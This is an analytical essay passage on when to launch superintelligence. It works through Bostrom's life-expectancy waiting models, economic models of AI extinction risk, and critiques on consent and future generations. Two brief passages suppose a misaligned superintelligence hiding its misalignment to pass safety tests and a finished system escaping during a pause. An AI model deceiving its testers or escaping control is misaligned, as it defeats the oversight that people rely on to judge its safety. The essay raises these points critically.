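The best time to launch depends on how many years of life the average person would gain and lose by waiting one more year. If the risk is 50 per cent and falls by about a tenth each year (*r* = 0.1), a year's wait lowers it by about 5 percentage points. Five per cent of 1,400 years is 70 years, and people also live through the year itself, so the gain is about 71 years. However, 2.5 per cent of people die during that year and lose an even chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years per person. Waiting is therefore clearly worthwhile. If the risk were only 5 per cent, people would gain about 8 years by waiting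 and lose about 33, so it would be better to launch at once.

The gain and the cost are equal when the launch risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *r* = 0.1, this is about 19 per cent. A risk that starts at 50 per cent takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. By then 21 per cent of the people alive at the start will have died, but waiting raises average life expectancy, measured at the start, to about 900 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

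Bostrom's appendix gives the same formula, though his tables describe safety progress as a percentage fall each year. A fall of 10 per cent a year corresponds to *r* = 0.105, which makes the wait 9.4 years, as in his table. The formula also reproduces every other wait in that table except the one for a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year. A reader recomputed the waits in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and found that this one should be about 31.4 years, not 14.3. The table below uses the corrected figure, and its second column comes from the formula.

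| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour launching advanced AI early. If the risk hardly falls, waiting achieves almost nothing while people go on dying. If it falls by 90 per cent a year, researchers will have done most of the useful work within two years. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate, so that each year of research helps but the work takes decades.

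The table also shows how much the result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, Hinton's lower estimate implies launching immediately and his higher one implies waiting more than nine years. If the work cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the model implies launching immediately even at Irving's 50 per cent. Many people would conclude from such slow progress that nobody should build the AI at all.

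The model also overstates how many people would die during a delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year would kill about 205 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in the first year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 per cent. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most deaths come in old age, which is still decades away for most people. If the death rate stayed at 0.76 per cent, it would be best to launch once the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19, which would mean waiting about 20 years if the risk started at 50 per cent. The death rate would actually rise as today's population aged, so the best wait is between 9 and 20 years, probably nearer 20.

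### Impatience, quality and caution

Bostrom tested his result by adding assumptions one at a time, so each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are his figures, and the thresholds follow from his formulas.

| Assumption added | Launching now beats never if risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Only life-years count | 97% | 9.4 years |
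| Each later year counts 3% less | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years add less and less value | 61% | 8.4 years |

Economists call the second assumption discounting. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the centuries after the first few decades count for almost nothing, so 1,400 years are worth only 1.8 times as much as 40. Even this modest rate lowers the threshold from 97 per cent to 44. Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn his basic result. That is fair for the waits in this row of his tables, but the threshold is much more sensitive. The waits are sensitive too if safety progress is slow. For a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

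A better life after success shortens the wait, but only up to a point, because people also have more to lose if the launch fails. Even if that life were infinitely good, people with this discount rate shouldn't launch at a risk above about 34 per cent while safety work was still cutting it by 10 per cent a year. Quality can also reverse the effect of impatience. When life is equally good before and after success, impatient people wait longer, because dying soon matters more to them than losing distant centuries. If life after success is twice as good, impatience makes them launch sooner so that they can start enjoying it.

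The last row assumes some aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that they value a tenth extra decade less than the first. Bostrom models this by valuing a life of *x* years (after discounting) at *x* to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies in health economics. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but, leaving discounting aside, would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death for a 60 per cent chance of doubling their remaining life. Most people would probably refuse that gamble too, and nobody has studied how people value a life of 1,400 years.

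### Who gains from an early launch

An average hazard of death can hide a serious conflict between old and young. Someone in their late eighties may have a one in ten chance of dying within the year. If the waiting formula uses that hazard instead of the average, with *r* still at 0.1, this person should want to launch as soon as the launch risk is below about 50 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the hazard that Bostrom expects everyone to have after a successful launch. For now, waiting does not reduce that person's expected life-years, however small the launch risk.

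Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and often less time to wait. On a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, this is a reason for everyone to go faster. Bostrom cites research showing that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

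Bostrom considers a rival view, which he calls the "full cup", that it is bad to die before about 70 but living much longer adds little. This would favour a longer wait, because the young would have a full life to lose and the old would have little to gain. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks old age seems unappealing mainly due to illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

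The study is good evidence that sick old people value their lives, but it fits poorly with another part of Bostrom's model. A patient who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health values a year of their present life at least eleven twelfths as much as a healthy one. Bostrom assumes that life after success would be twice as good as life now, which makes a present year worth only half as much as a later one, though he has much more than good health in mind.

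### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's more detailed model divides the wait into the time until someone can build superintelligence and a deliberate pause between building it and launching it. He expects delay to be much more useful in the second period, because researchers could study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones, and could even use it to help with safety work.

In his scenarios, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent from then on. Pausing for the first two periods, about 16 months, cuts the risk almost in half. Before the system exists, the same reduction would take nearly 13 years at a rate of 5 per cent a year.

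This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose superintelligence is five years away, safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then, and the initial risk is 20 or 50 per cent. Bostrom calculates that if developers could finish the system immediately, they should do so and then pause for 16 months before launching it. People would get the benefits almost four years sooner than if developers launched on the original date without a pause. At an initial risk of 80 per cent, he calculates that developers should not speed up at all and should pause for just over two years before launch.

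The slogan depends on the assumed burst of safety progress. Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's tables last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumed progress would slow down. If the real system were too strange for researchers to understand quickly, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it. The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a finished system might escape during the pause, or someone might steal it.

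In another version, nobody knows the true risk, and researchers test the system as they improve it. The chance that it fails each test equals its risk at the time, so a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. The launch date then depends on the test results instead of being fixed in advance. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15 to 11.5 per cent. In others, testing brings the launch forward. Across the eight scenarios, the average risk at launch is still between 4 and 21 per cent.

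Relying on those tests means assuming that a dangerous system won't deliberately behave well to pass them. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well understand its situation and hide its misalignment. In that case, passing a test would be much weaker evidence of safety.

### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy, because nobody controls the launch date and attempts to change it have other effects. If a pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another when it would help. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or into military programmes if the rules exempted them. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent, and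 the authorities enforcing it could become oppressive.

He is most comfortable with a leading developer using up its own lead, much as Amodei proposed for the democracies. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but he thinks it would carry more of these dangers. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would stop work from moving elsewhere, but it would also be the most likely to become permanent. He also suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the big computing centres were idle.

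One commenter objected that most of these points describe pauses that fail and don't argue against a pause that works. This is partly fair, but governments have to choose between policies without knowing which will work. Bostrom's preferred method has an equally practical problem, since he notes that any developer's lead over its competitors is only a few months, while many of the pauses he calculates last more than a year. To pause that long, developers would usually need the sort of agreement he worries about.

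### Whose lives count, and what else people value

The most common complaint is that Bostrom chose a moral view that guarantees his conclusion. If only existing people matter, and only superintelligence can save them from death, it is not surprising that they should take enormous risks to get it. Bostrom replied to commenters that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a sensible morality, and that philosophers can learn from working out each part separately.

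That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but readers could easily miss the condition. Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here, the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that a certain moral view implies hurrying. Bostrom states the condition in his title and abstract. But he also writes, without qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, and readers will remember the analogy much better than the condition.

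Giving even a little weight to future generations can justify a much longer delay. One commenter used Bostrom's waiting model to calculate how long people would wait to build advanced AI if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk of extinction from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. The chance of extinction would fall from about 19 to 6 per cent, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

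Jan Kulveit, another commenter, pointed out that existing people care about more than their own life-years. They may want happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he had put off. He also argued that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out, because a grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers.

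This answer leaves out the risk to the rest of the family. A grandmother might gladly risk an operation that could kill only her, but refuse the same odds if failure would also kill her grandchildren. The surgery analogy is misleading because a patient who dies in surgery normally leaves the family alive, whereas a failed launch of superintelligence could kill them all. Surgeons can also estimate the danger from earlier operations, but there have been no earlier launches of superintelligence to learn from.

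### When a few long lives outweigh many deaths

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that launch risk could also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that, on this reading, killing 97 of every 100 people today so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would raise average life expectancy from 40 to 42 years. A 97 per cent chance of killing everyone, with 1,400 years of life for all if they survived, would raise it by the same amount. Almost everyone would call the first deal monstrous. The reader added that the gamble with everyone's lives is even worse if future generations matter at all, because the survivors of the first deal could at least have descendants.

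Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable. It leaves out how years of life are distributed among people and the declining value of extra years. He also sees a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to progress, and said the deal would be extremely unequal because it would leave some people dead and others with 1,400 years.

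This defends the simple model well enough, but the later models still add up gains and losses in much the same way. The acceptable risks are lower in these models, but a large gain for those who survive can still make up for a substantial chance that nobody does. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress is also less comforting for the developers, because they would be starting the machine.

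Another difficulty is that failure may not kill everyone. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might spare some or all of humanity, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. A commenter raised the opposite possibility, that the powerful might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The models equate failure with death, so they don't cover a future in which people would rather be dead.

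### Who should consent

Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, even though a patient normally has to agree to surgery, and calls this a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". He admits that requiring agreement from every person on Earth would amount to a complete ban. But he thinks the builders of superintelligence should at least have consent "from a solid majority of the world's population".

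Häggström doubts that they would get it. He expects that most ordinary people would think it absurd to accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He gives no survey evidence, but he is right that Bostrom derives what people should want without asking them. Häggström is 58, so he isn't speaking only for the young and healthy.

Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit. He agreed that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but said someone can still work out the risks and benefits to help the patient choose. The analysis would be useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He also expects the actual decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate", so he is more interested in how people might influence it.

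This answers the charge that calculating the odds is elitist, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on those odds. A majority vote wouldn't amount to medical consent, because 60 patients on a ward can't consent to surgery for the other 40. It would be more like a democratic decision to go to war, which binds people who voted against it. That is still a much better basis for risking everyone's life than the wishes of a few companies.

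Under Häggström's rule, a healthy majority could refuse a risk that a terminally ill minority would gladly take, and those patients haven't consented to the delay. But a launch would endanger the majority without their agreement, whereas waiting would leave the patients with the illness they already had. Most people think this difference matters, even if a sum of life-years doesn't include it. No institution can currently hold such a vote, so applying the rule now would mean waiting until one could.

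### What success would have to bring

In all these models, the mortality hazard drops to 1 in 1,400 on the day of a successful launch. Bostrom himself gives a reason to doubt such a sudden drop. He doesn't expect AI systems slightly short of superintelligence to lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach most of the world. A superintelligence might complete these steps much faster, but it could still need decades to learn whether its treatments keep people young.

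The table below applies Bostrom's formulas to successes that bring smaller benefits. Launching now gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching if the launch risk is below the threshold shown.

| What success brings | Threshold with no discounting | Threshold with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years for everyone, at once | 97% | 44% |
| The same, but only after 20 years | 95% | 21% |
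| 20 extra years for everyone | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 years for one person in ten | 77% | 7% |
| 1,400 years for one person in a hundred | 25% | 0.8% |

A 20-year delay between launch and treatment hardly matters to perfectly patient people, who would still have centuries to gain if they survived, but it halves the risk worth taking for people who discount the future at 3 per cent a year. With that delay, a launch last year could not have saved the 170,000 people who die today. A quicker launch would instead save people who would otherwise die shortly before the treatment arrived.

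The case for speed would be weaker if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that other research would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them could expect to live that long. One commenter complained that he examines the pace of safety work in detail but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. If Amodei is right about how much AI can do for biology, developers could perhaps deliver some of the promised years of life without taking the full risk.

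The models' assumption that everyone benefits matters even more. One reader asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the acceptable launch risk would fall to around 1 in 80,000.

Even that threshold allows too much risk for the other eight billion people, who would gain nothing from the launch. Suppose one person in a hundred received the treatment and the launch risk was 25 per cent. Average remaining life expectancy would rise slightly, but for the other 99 it would fall from 40 years to 30. Bostrom's paper leaves out the question of who would benefit most, but the answer determines whether most people have any reason to agree to the launch.

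## The case when future generations count

Bostrom's 2026 models leave out everyone whose existence depends on what we choose. On the impersonal view, which includes them, extinction would mean the loss of every later generation as well as the present one. Bostrom had concluded more than twenty years earlier that this view strongly favours caution.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, noted that stars radiate energy into empty space that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people at any one time. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent about 30 trillion possible lives. If computers could run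 minds like ours, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because extinction loses the whole future while a delay loses only the beginning of it. For a utilitarian, who wants the largest possible total of well-being, speed is still valuable, since hastening technology by one second could apparently do more good than a lifetime of charity.

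Suppose the good future would last a billion years if it started today, every year would be equally valuable, and it would end when the stars burned out, however late it started. Starting a year late would lose a billionth of it. A safety project that raised the chance of getting that future by one percentage point would be worth 1 per cent of a billion years, so it would justify a delay of about ten million years. Realistic delays last years or decades, and a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it raised that chance by at least one in a hundred million.

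The number of lives per second cancels out of this comparison, so someone who doubts that computers could ever run minds can still accept it. The argument does assume that a happy life nobody ever lives is a real loss, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. If each year counted 1 per cent less than the year before, a year's delay would lose about 1 per cent of the future's value, and one percentage point of survival would be worth a delay of only one year. Most utilitarians reject that kind of discounting, but weighing goods this large is morally dangerous, because almost any present harm looks small beside them.

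Bostrom also allowed an exception in 2003. Someone who cared only about existing people would see extinction as the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster comparable to world poverty or disease. Such a person should put more emphasis on speed if existing people had some chance of living to enjoy the distant future. Bostrom's 2026 paper develops this exception, so it departs less from his earlier view than some of his admirers thought.

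### Risks that don't wait for AI

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could end humanity's future during the delay, and the ten-million-year figure excludes such risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping us out in any year. For human-made catastrophes, they use the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of about 0.1 per cent a year.

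The table shows the longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, at different levels of this background existential risk. It assumes that survival is otherwise almost certain and that the background risk ends when the delay ends.

| Yearly risk of catastrophe while waiting | Delay worth accepting for one percentage point |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million years |
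| 1 in 870,000 | 8,700 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years |
| 1% | 1 year |

Safety can still matter more than speed at a background risk of 0.1 per cent, but only if each year of delay raises the chance of a good outcome by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That is easy to achieve if the launch risk is high and falling quickly, but hard if safety work is going badly.

### How much risk is growth worth?

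Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, left background risk out and asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept for faster growth. A journal published the article the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones imagined a benevolent planner who decides how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate *g* but has a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption per person and the probability of survival are

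c = c₀e^(gT) and S = e^(−δT)

To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treated all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The planner should keep the AI running until the growth from one more year is worth no more than the lives it endangers, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and put average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is now roughly 6.

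As people get richer, another dollar means less to them and another year of life is worth more dollars. How quickly this happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Jones wrote well-being, *u*, and the value of a year of life as

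u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) − 1 / (γ − 1)

When γ is 1, both become ū + log c. Jones set ū so that *v* equals 6 at today's consumption, c = 1.

Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year. Then *g*/*δ* is 10, and the planner runs it until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. With γ at 2, ū is 7 and *v* is 7*c* − 1, so consumption has to reach 11/7 of its present level, which takes four and a half years. With γ at 1, the logarithm of consumption has to rise by 4, so consumption has to reach 55 times its present level.

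| γ | Time the AI should run | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ. The threshold is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones admitted that his risk figures were "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below that threshold.

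People with different incomes would also choose differently, so a single launch can't satisfy everyone. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a *v* of 2.5 instead of 6, so a year of life is worth only two and a half years of that person's own consumption. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, this person would want the AI to run for more than five years and would accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction, while the average American would want it off.

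The most important number for the promise of abundance is ū. With γ at 2, ū caps well-being at 7 on Jones's scale. Well-being today is already 6, so even unlimited wealth would make an average American's life only a sixth better. The more strongly someone believes, as Keynes did, that people can have enough, the less risk they should accept to make rich countries richer.

### Why longer life changes the answer

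Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk when the AI starts up. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and 200-year lives | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and 200-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
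| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, going from 10 per cent growth to infinite consumption hardly changes the acceptable risk, but doubling life expectancy multiplies it about sixfold. Extra consumption adds less to a person's life the more they already have, whereas a second century of life could be as good as the first, apart from any discounting. Extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so Jones describes the two as "in the same units".

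More concern for the future can then either lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowered the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption alone fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent (with γ at 2), because the planner cared more about the generations that extinction would prevent. But when AI also doubled life expectancy, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent.

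This strange result comes from adding up well-being across people. Jones kept the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths made the population grow faster for ever, and a patient planner valued all the extra people. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and a planner who counts total well-being would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve that.

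The example works only if the world can support the larger population that longer lives would produce. If it could support only a fixed number of people at a time, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. People alive today would still have a strong reason to want the medicine, but future generations as a whole would gain much less from it. Longer life is therefore a stronger reason to accept risk on the person-affecting view than on the impersonal one.

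### Later estimates

In Jones's model, waiting doesn't make the AI safer, though he noted that delay might be best while safety work was still reducing the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* added pauses for safety work. An August 2025 update to the extension reported that a coding error had made the program miss the best solutions, and that a pause was best in some cases once the error was fixed.

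In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) considered spending rather than waiting. He estimated that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk was justified even when he gave no weight to future generations. The case for more safety work therefore doesn't depend on accepting the argument of *Astronomical Waste*.

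In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026), Growiec and Prettner reached far more cautious results than Jones. They also assumed no extinction risk without AI, and compared ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent with much faster growth after AI takes over. With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, their planner would accept at most a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction if γ were 1, 0.28 per cent if it were 1.5 (misprinted in the paper as 0.0028 per cent), and about 0.001 per cent if it were 2.

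These limits are tiny largely because of how Growiec and Prettner measure well-being. Their results imply that a year of life today is worth about 430 years of consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when γ is 2. Jones's figure of 6 comes from estimates of how people actually trade money against danger, so his thresholds are more believable. Both papers still support caution when γ is well above 1.

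Growiec and Prettner also found that, with γ at 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, well-being that far away counts for less than 1/300 as much as well-being today, so the planner gives future generations almost no weight even though it includes them in the sum.

### Could speed be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, argued in 2020 that slow growth could itself be dangerous. He suggested that we live in a "time of perils", able to destroy ourselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the danger at first, but people would sooner come to value staying alive over consuming more. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), he explained that the chance of catastrophe depends on the total risk over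 time, which faster growth can reduce.

Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, for a total risk of about 10 per cent. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.15 per cent, the total would still fall to about 7 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner built a fuller model in which the yearly risk is

δ = δ̄A^α x^β

*A* is the level of technology, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. Better technology raises the risk, and a larger sacrifice lowers it. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, because otherwise people keep valuing extra consumption too highly to give up enough of it. The diminishing value of consumption made Jones's planner reluctant to gamble, and here it also makes a richer world safer.

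In the paper's main example, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. If reaching advanced AI ten years sooner added even one percentage point to the launch risk, humanity would be worse off.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that permanent stagnation isn't safe. At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and almost no chance of lasting 10,000. But a ten-year pause at that rate would lower humanity's chance of survival by only about one percentage point. Their result is therefore a much better argument against permanent stagnation than against a pause.

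Their conclusion also depends on all technology speeding up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace, and faster growth in everything else reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero. People have a similar fear about AI, that systems may improve faster than anyone learns to control them.

Whether speed reduces risk also depends on the source of the danger. A stockpile of nuclear weapons is dangerous for as long as it exists, so leaving that state sooner reduces the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "state risk". They call the danger of a change itself, such as starting up a new kind of AI, "transition risk", and making the change sooner doesn't reduce it. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". But a passage quoted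 in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that when hurrying makes experiments disproportionately dangerous, going faster than a certain rate can increase the risk. The business newsletter's conclusion that speed is "the only instrument" for reducing exposure to danger doesn't account for this.

A wealthy society also has to choose safety, which is hard in a race. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft objected that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. This seems a serious problem for the theory, since the companies and countries now racing to build AI are among the richest in history. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, though they think the true figure was much higher. For comparison, one per cent of American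 GDP is roughly $300 billion.

### When to stop waiting

Superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, so waiting for a safer launch means living with those dangers for longer. Bostrom summarises a simple model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. Suppose the background risk is *h* a year, the launch risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a rate *r*, and a successful launch removes all other existential risk. If the launch happens after *t* years, humanity's chance of coming through is

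e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch grows by a larger proportion each year than the background risk takes away. The two are equal when the launch risk has fallen to

p* = h / (h + r)

With a background risk of 0.1 per cent and a launch risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, this threshold is just under 1 per cent. A government that expected a 1 per cent chance of its own destruction each year, and cared mainly about avoiding it, would launch when the launch risk was almost 9 per cent. Frightened governments may therefore take risks that are bad for humanity as a whole.

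With no background risk, the best choice under the formula is to wait for as long as safety work still helps, and the only limit is the loss from delay described in *Astronomical Waste*. Even then, the wait is short by cosmic standards. If the launch risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with a billion-year future to lose should wait about 170 years. By then the risk would be about one in a hundred million, and another year of safety work would gain less than the delay would lose.

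### The same launch under both views

Binder's formula has the same form as the one for existing people, (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), but uses the danger to humanity instead of the danger to a person. The two views disagree so much about how long to wait because people in Bostrom's model die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year, 25 times the 0.1 per cent background risk to humanity. The table applies both formulas to a launch risk that starts at 50 per cent.

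| Yearly fall in launch risk | Wait if only existing people count | Wait if all generations count, 0.1% background risk | The same, with 1% background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years | 3 months |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |

If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year and the background risk is 0.1 per cent, waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 would raise humanity's chance of surviving from about 81 to 95 per cent. But by then 61 per cent of the people alive at the start would have died, compared with 21 per cent after the shorter wait. Both death figures are too high because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate. Many living people would lose their chance of a much longer life in exchange for the extra safety of later generations.

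When safety progress is very fast, both views recommend waiting only a few years, but when it is slow, their recommendations are hard to reconcile. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, existing people do best on average if advanced AI is built immediately, even with a 50 per cent chance that it kills them, while the impersonal view may recommend waiting until long after they have all died.

The last column shows that counting future generations doesn't always favour a long wait. If the world faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year from other causes and AI safety improved slowly, even someone who cared equally about all generations should launch superintelligence almost immediately. Anyone who uses this argument for speed has to show that the background risk is that high, that superintelligence would remove it and that nothing else could do so sooner. They also have to show that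 the risk doesn't come largely from AI itself. If weaker AI systems make engineered pandemics or war more likely, slowing AI down would also reduce the background risk.

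## Whether an ideal end licenses harmful means

If future generations count, so many people could benefit from a good future that almost anything that makes it slightly more likely can seem justified. Some of the best-known political thinkers of the twentieth century believed that this kind of reasoning helped produce that century's dictatorships. Critics of the AI industry now make a similar argument about companies that promise abundance.

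### How a blueprint leads to violence

In his 1947 address *Utopia and Violence*, the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that blueprint utopianism is self-defeating and likely to end in violence. Blueprint utopianism is the view that people should first decide what the ideal society looks like and then work out how to get there. In Popper's account, this view seems to follow from an idea most people would find sensible, that an action is rational only if it serves some end.

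The first difficulty is choosing the ideal, because people can use science to work out how to reach an end but not which end to choose. A scientist can't use physics to decide whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb, for example. Popper thought that argument could still help people who were willing to listen, but he doubted that it could settle every dispute about the ideal society. People with rival blueprints are therefore much like followers of rival religions. Each group has to win the others over or crush them, because its plan can work only if everyone pursues the same aim.

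A new society also takes decades to build, and people change their minds in the meantime. If the planners change the aim halfway, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction. To keep the aim fixed, they turn to propaganda and silence their critics.

Popper also objected that planners who remake many institutions at once can't tell which change had which effect, an argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces to his books of the 1940s. Suppose a government makes ten changes together, from who owns the farms to how long children stay at school. Each change could have been made or left out, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, and the government sees the result of only one. If the harvest fails, the new owners may be to blame, or longer schooling may have left too few young people to bring it in. The planners have to improvise, and they have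 silenced the people who could have told them what was going wrong, as happened in China's Great Leap Forward.

Popper's conclusion doesn't follow quite as strictly as he suggests. Monks and members of communes have tried blueprints on themselves for centuries and left everyone else alone. Force becomes necessary only when a plan needs everyone to take part, including people who would rather not. So it matters whether an AI project is that kind of plan.

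Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, blamed utopian violence on certainty more than on planning. In *A Message to the 21st Century*, written for a ceremony in Toronto in 1994, he argued that people who are sure they can reach a perfect society must think any sacrifice for it is justified. They first try to persuade those who resist, then pass laws against them, and finally resort to terror. Berlin thought they were wrong to believe that the central questions of human life have one true answer, because the things people value conflict. Complete freedom would let the strong prey on the weak, and perfect equality would mean holding back the most gifted.

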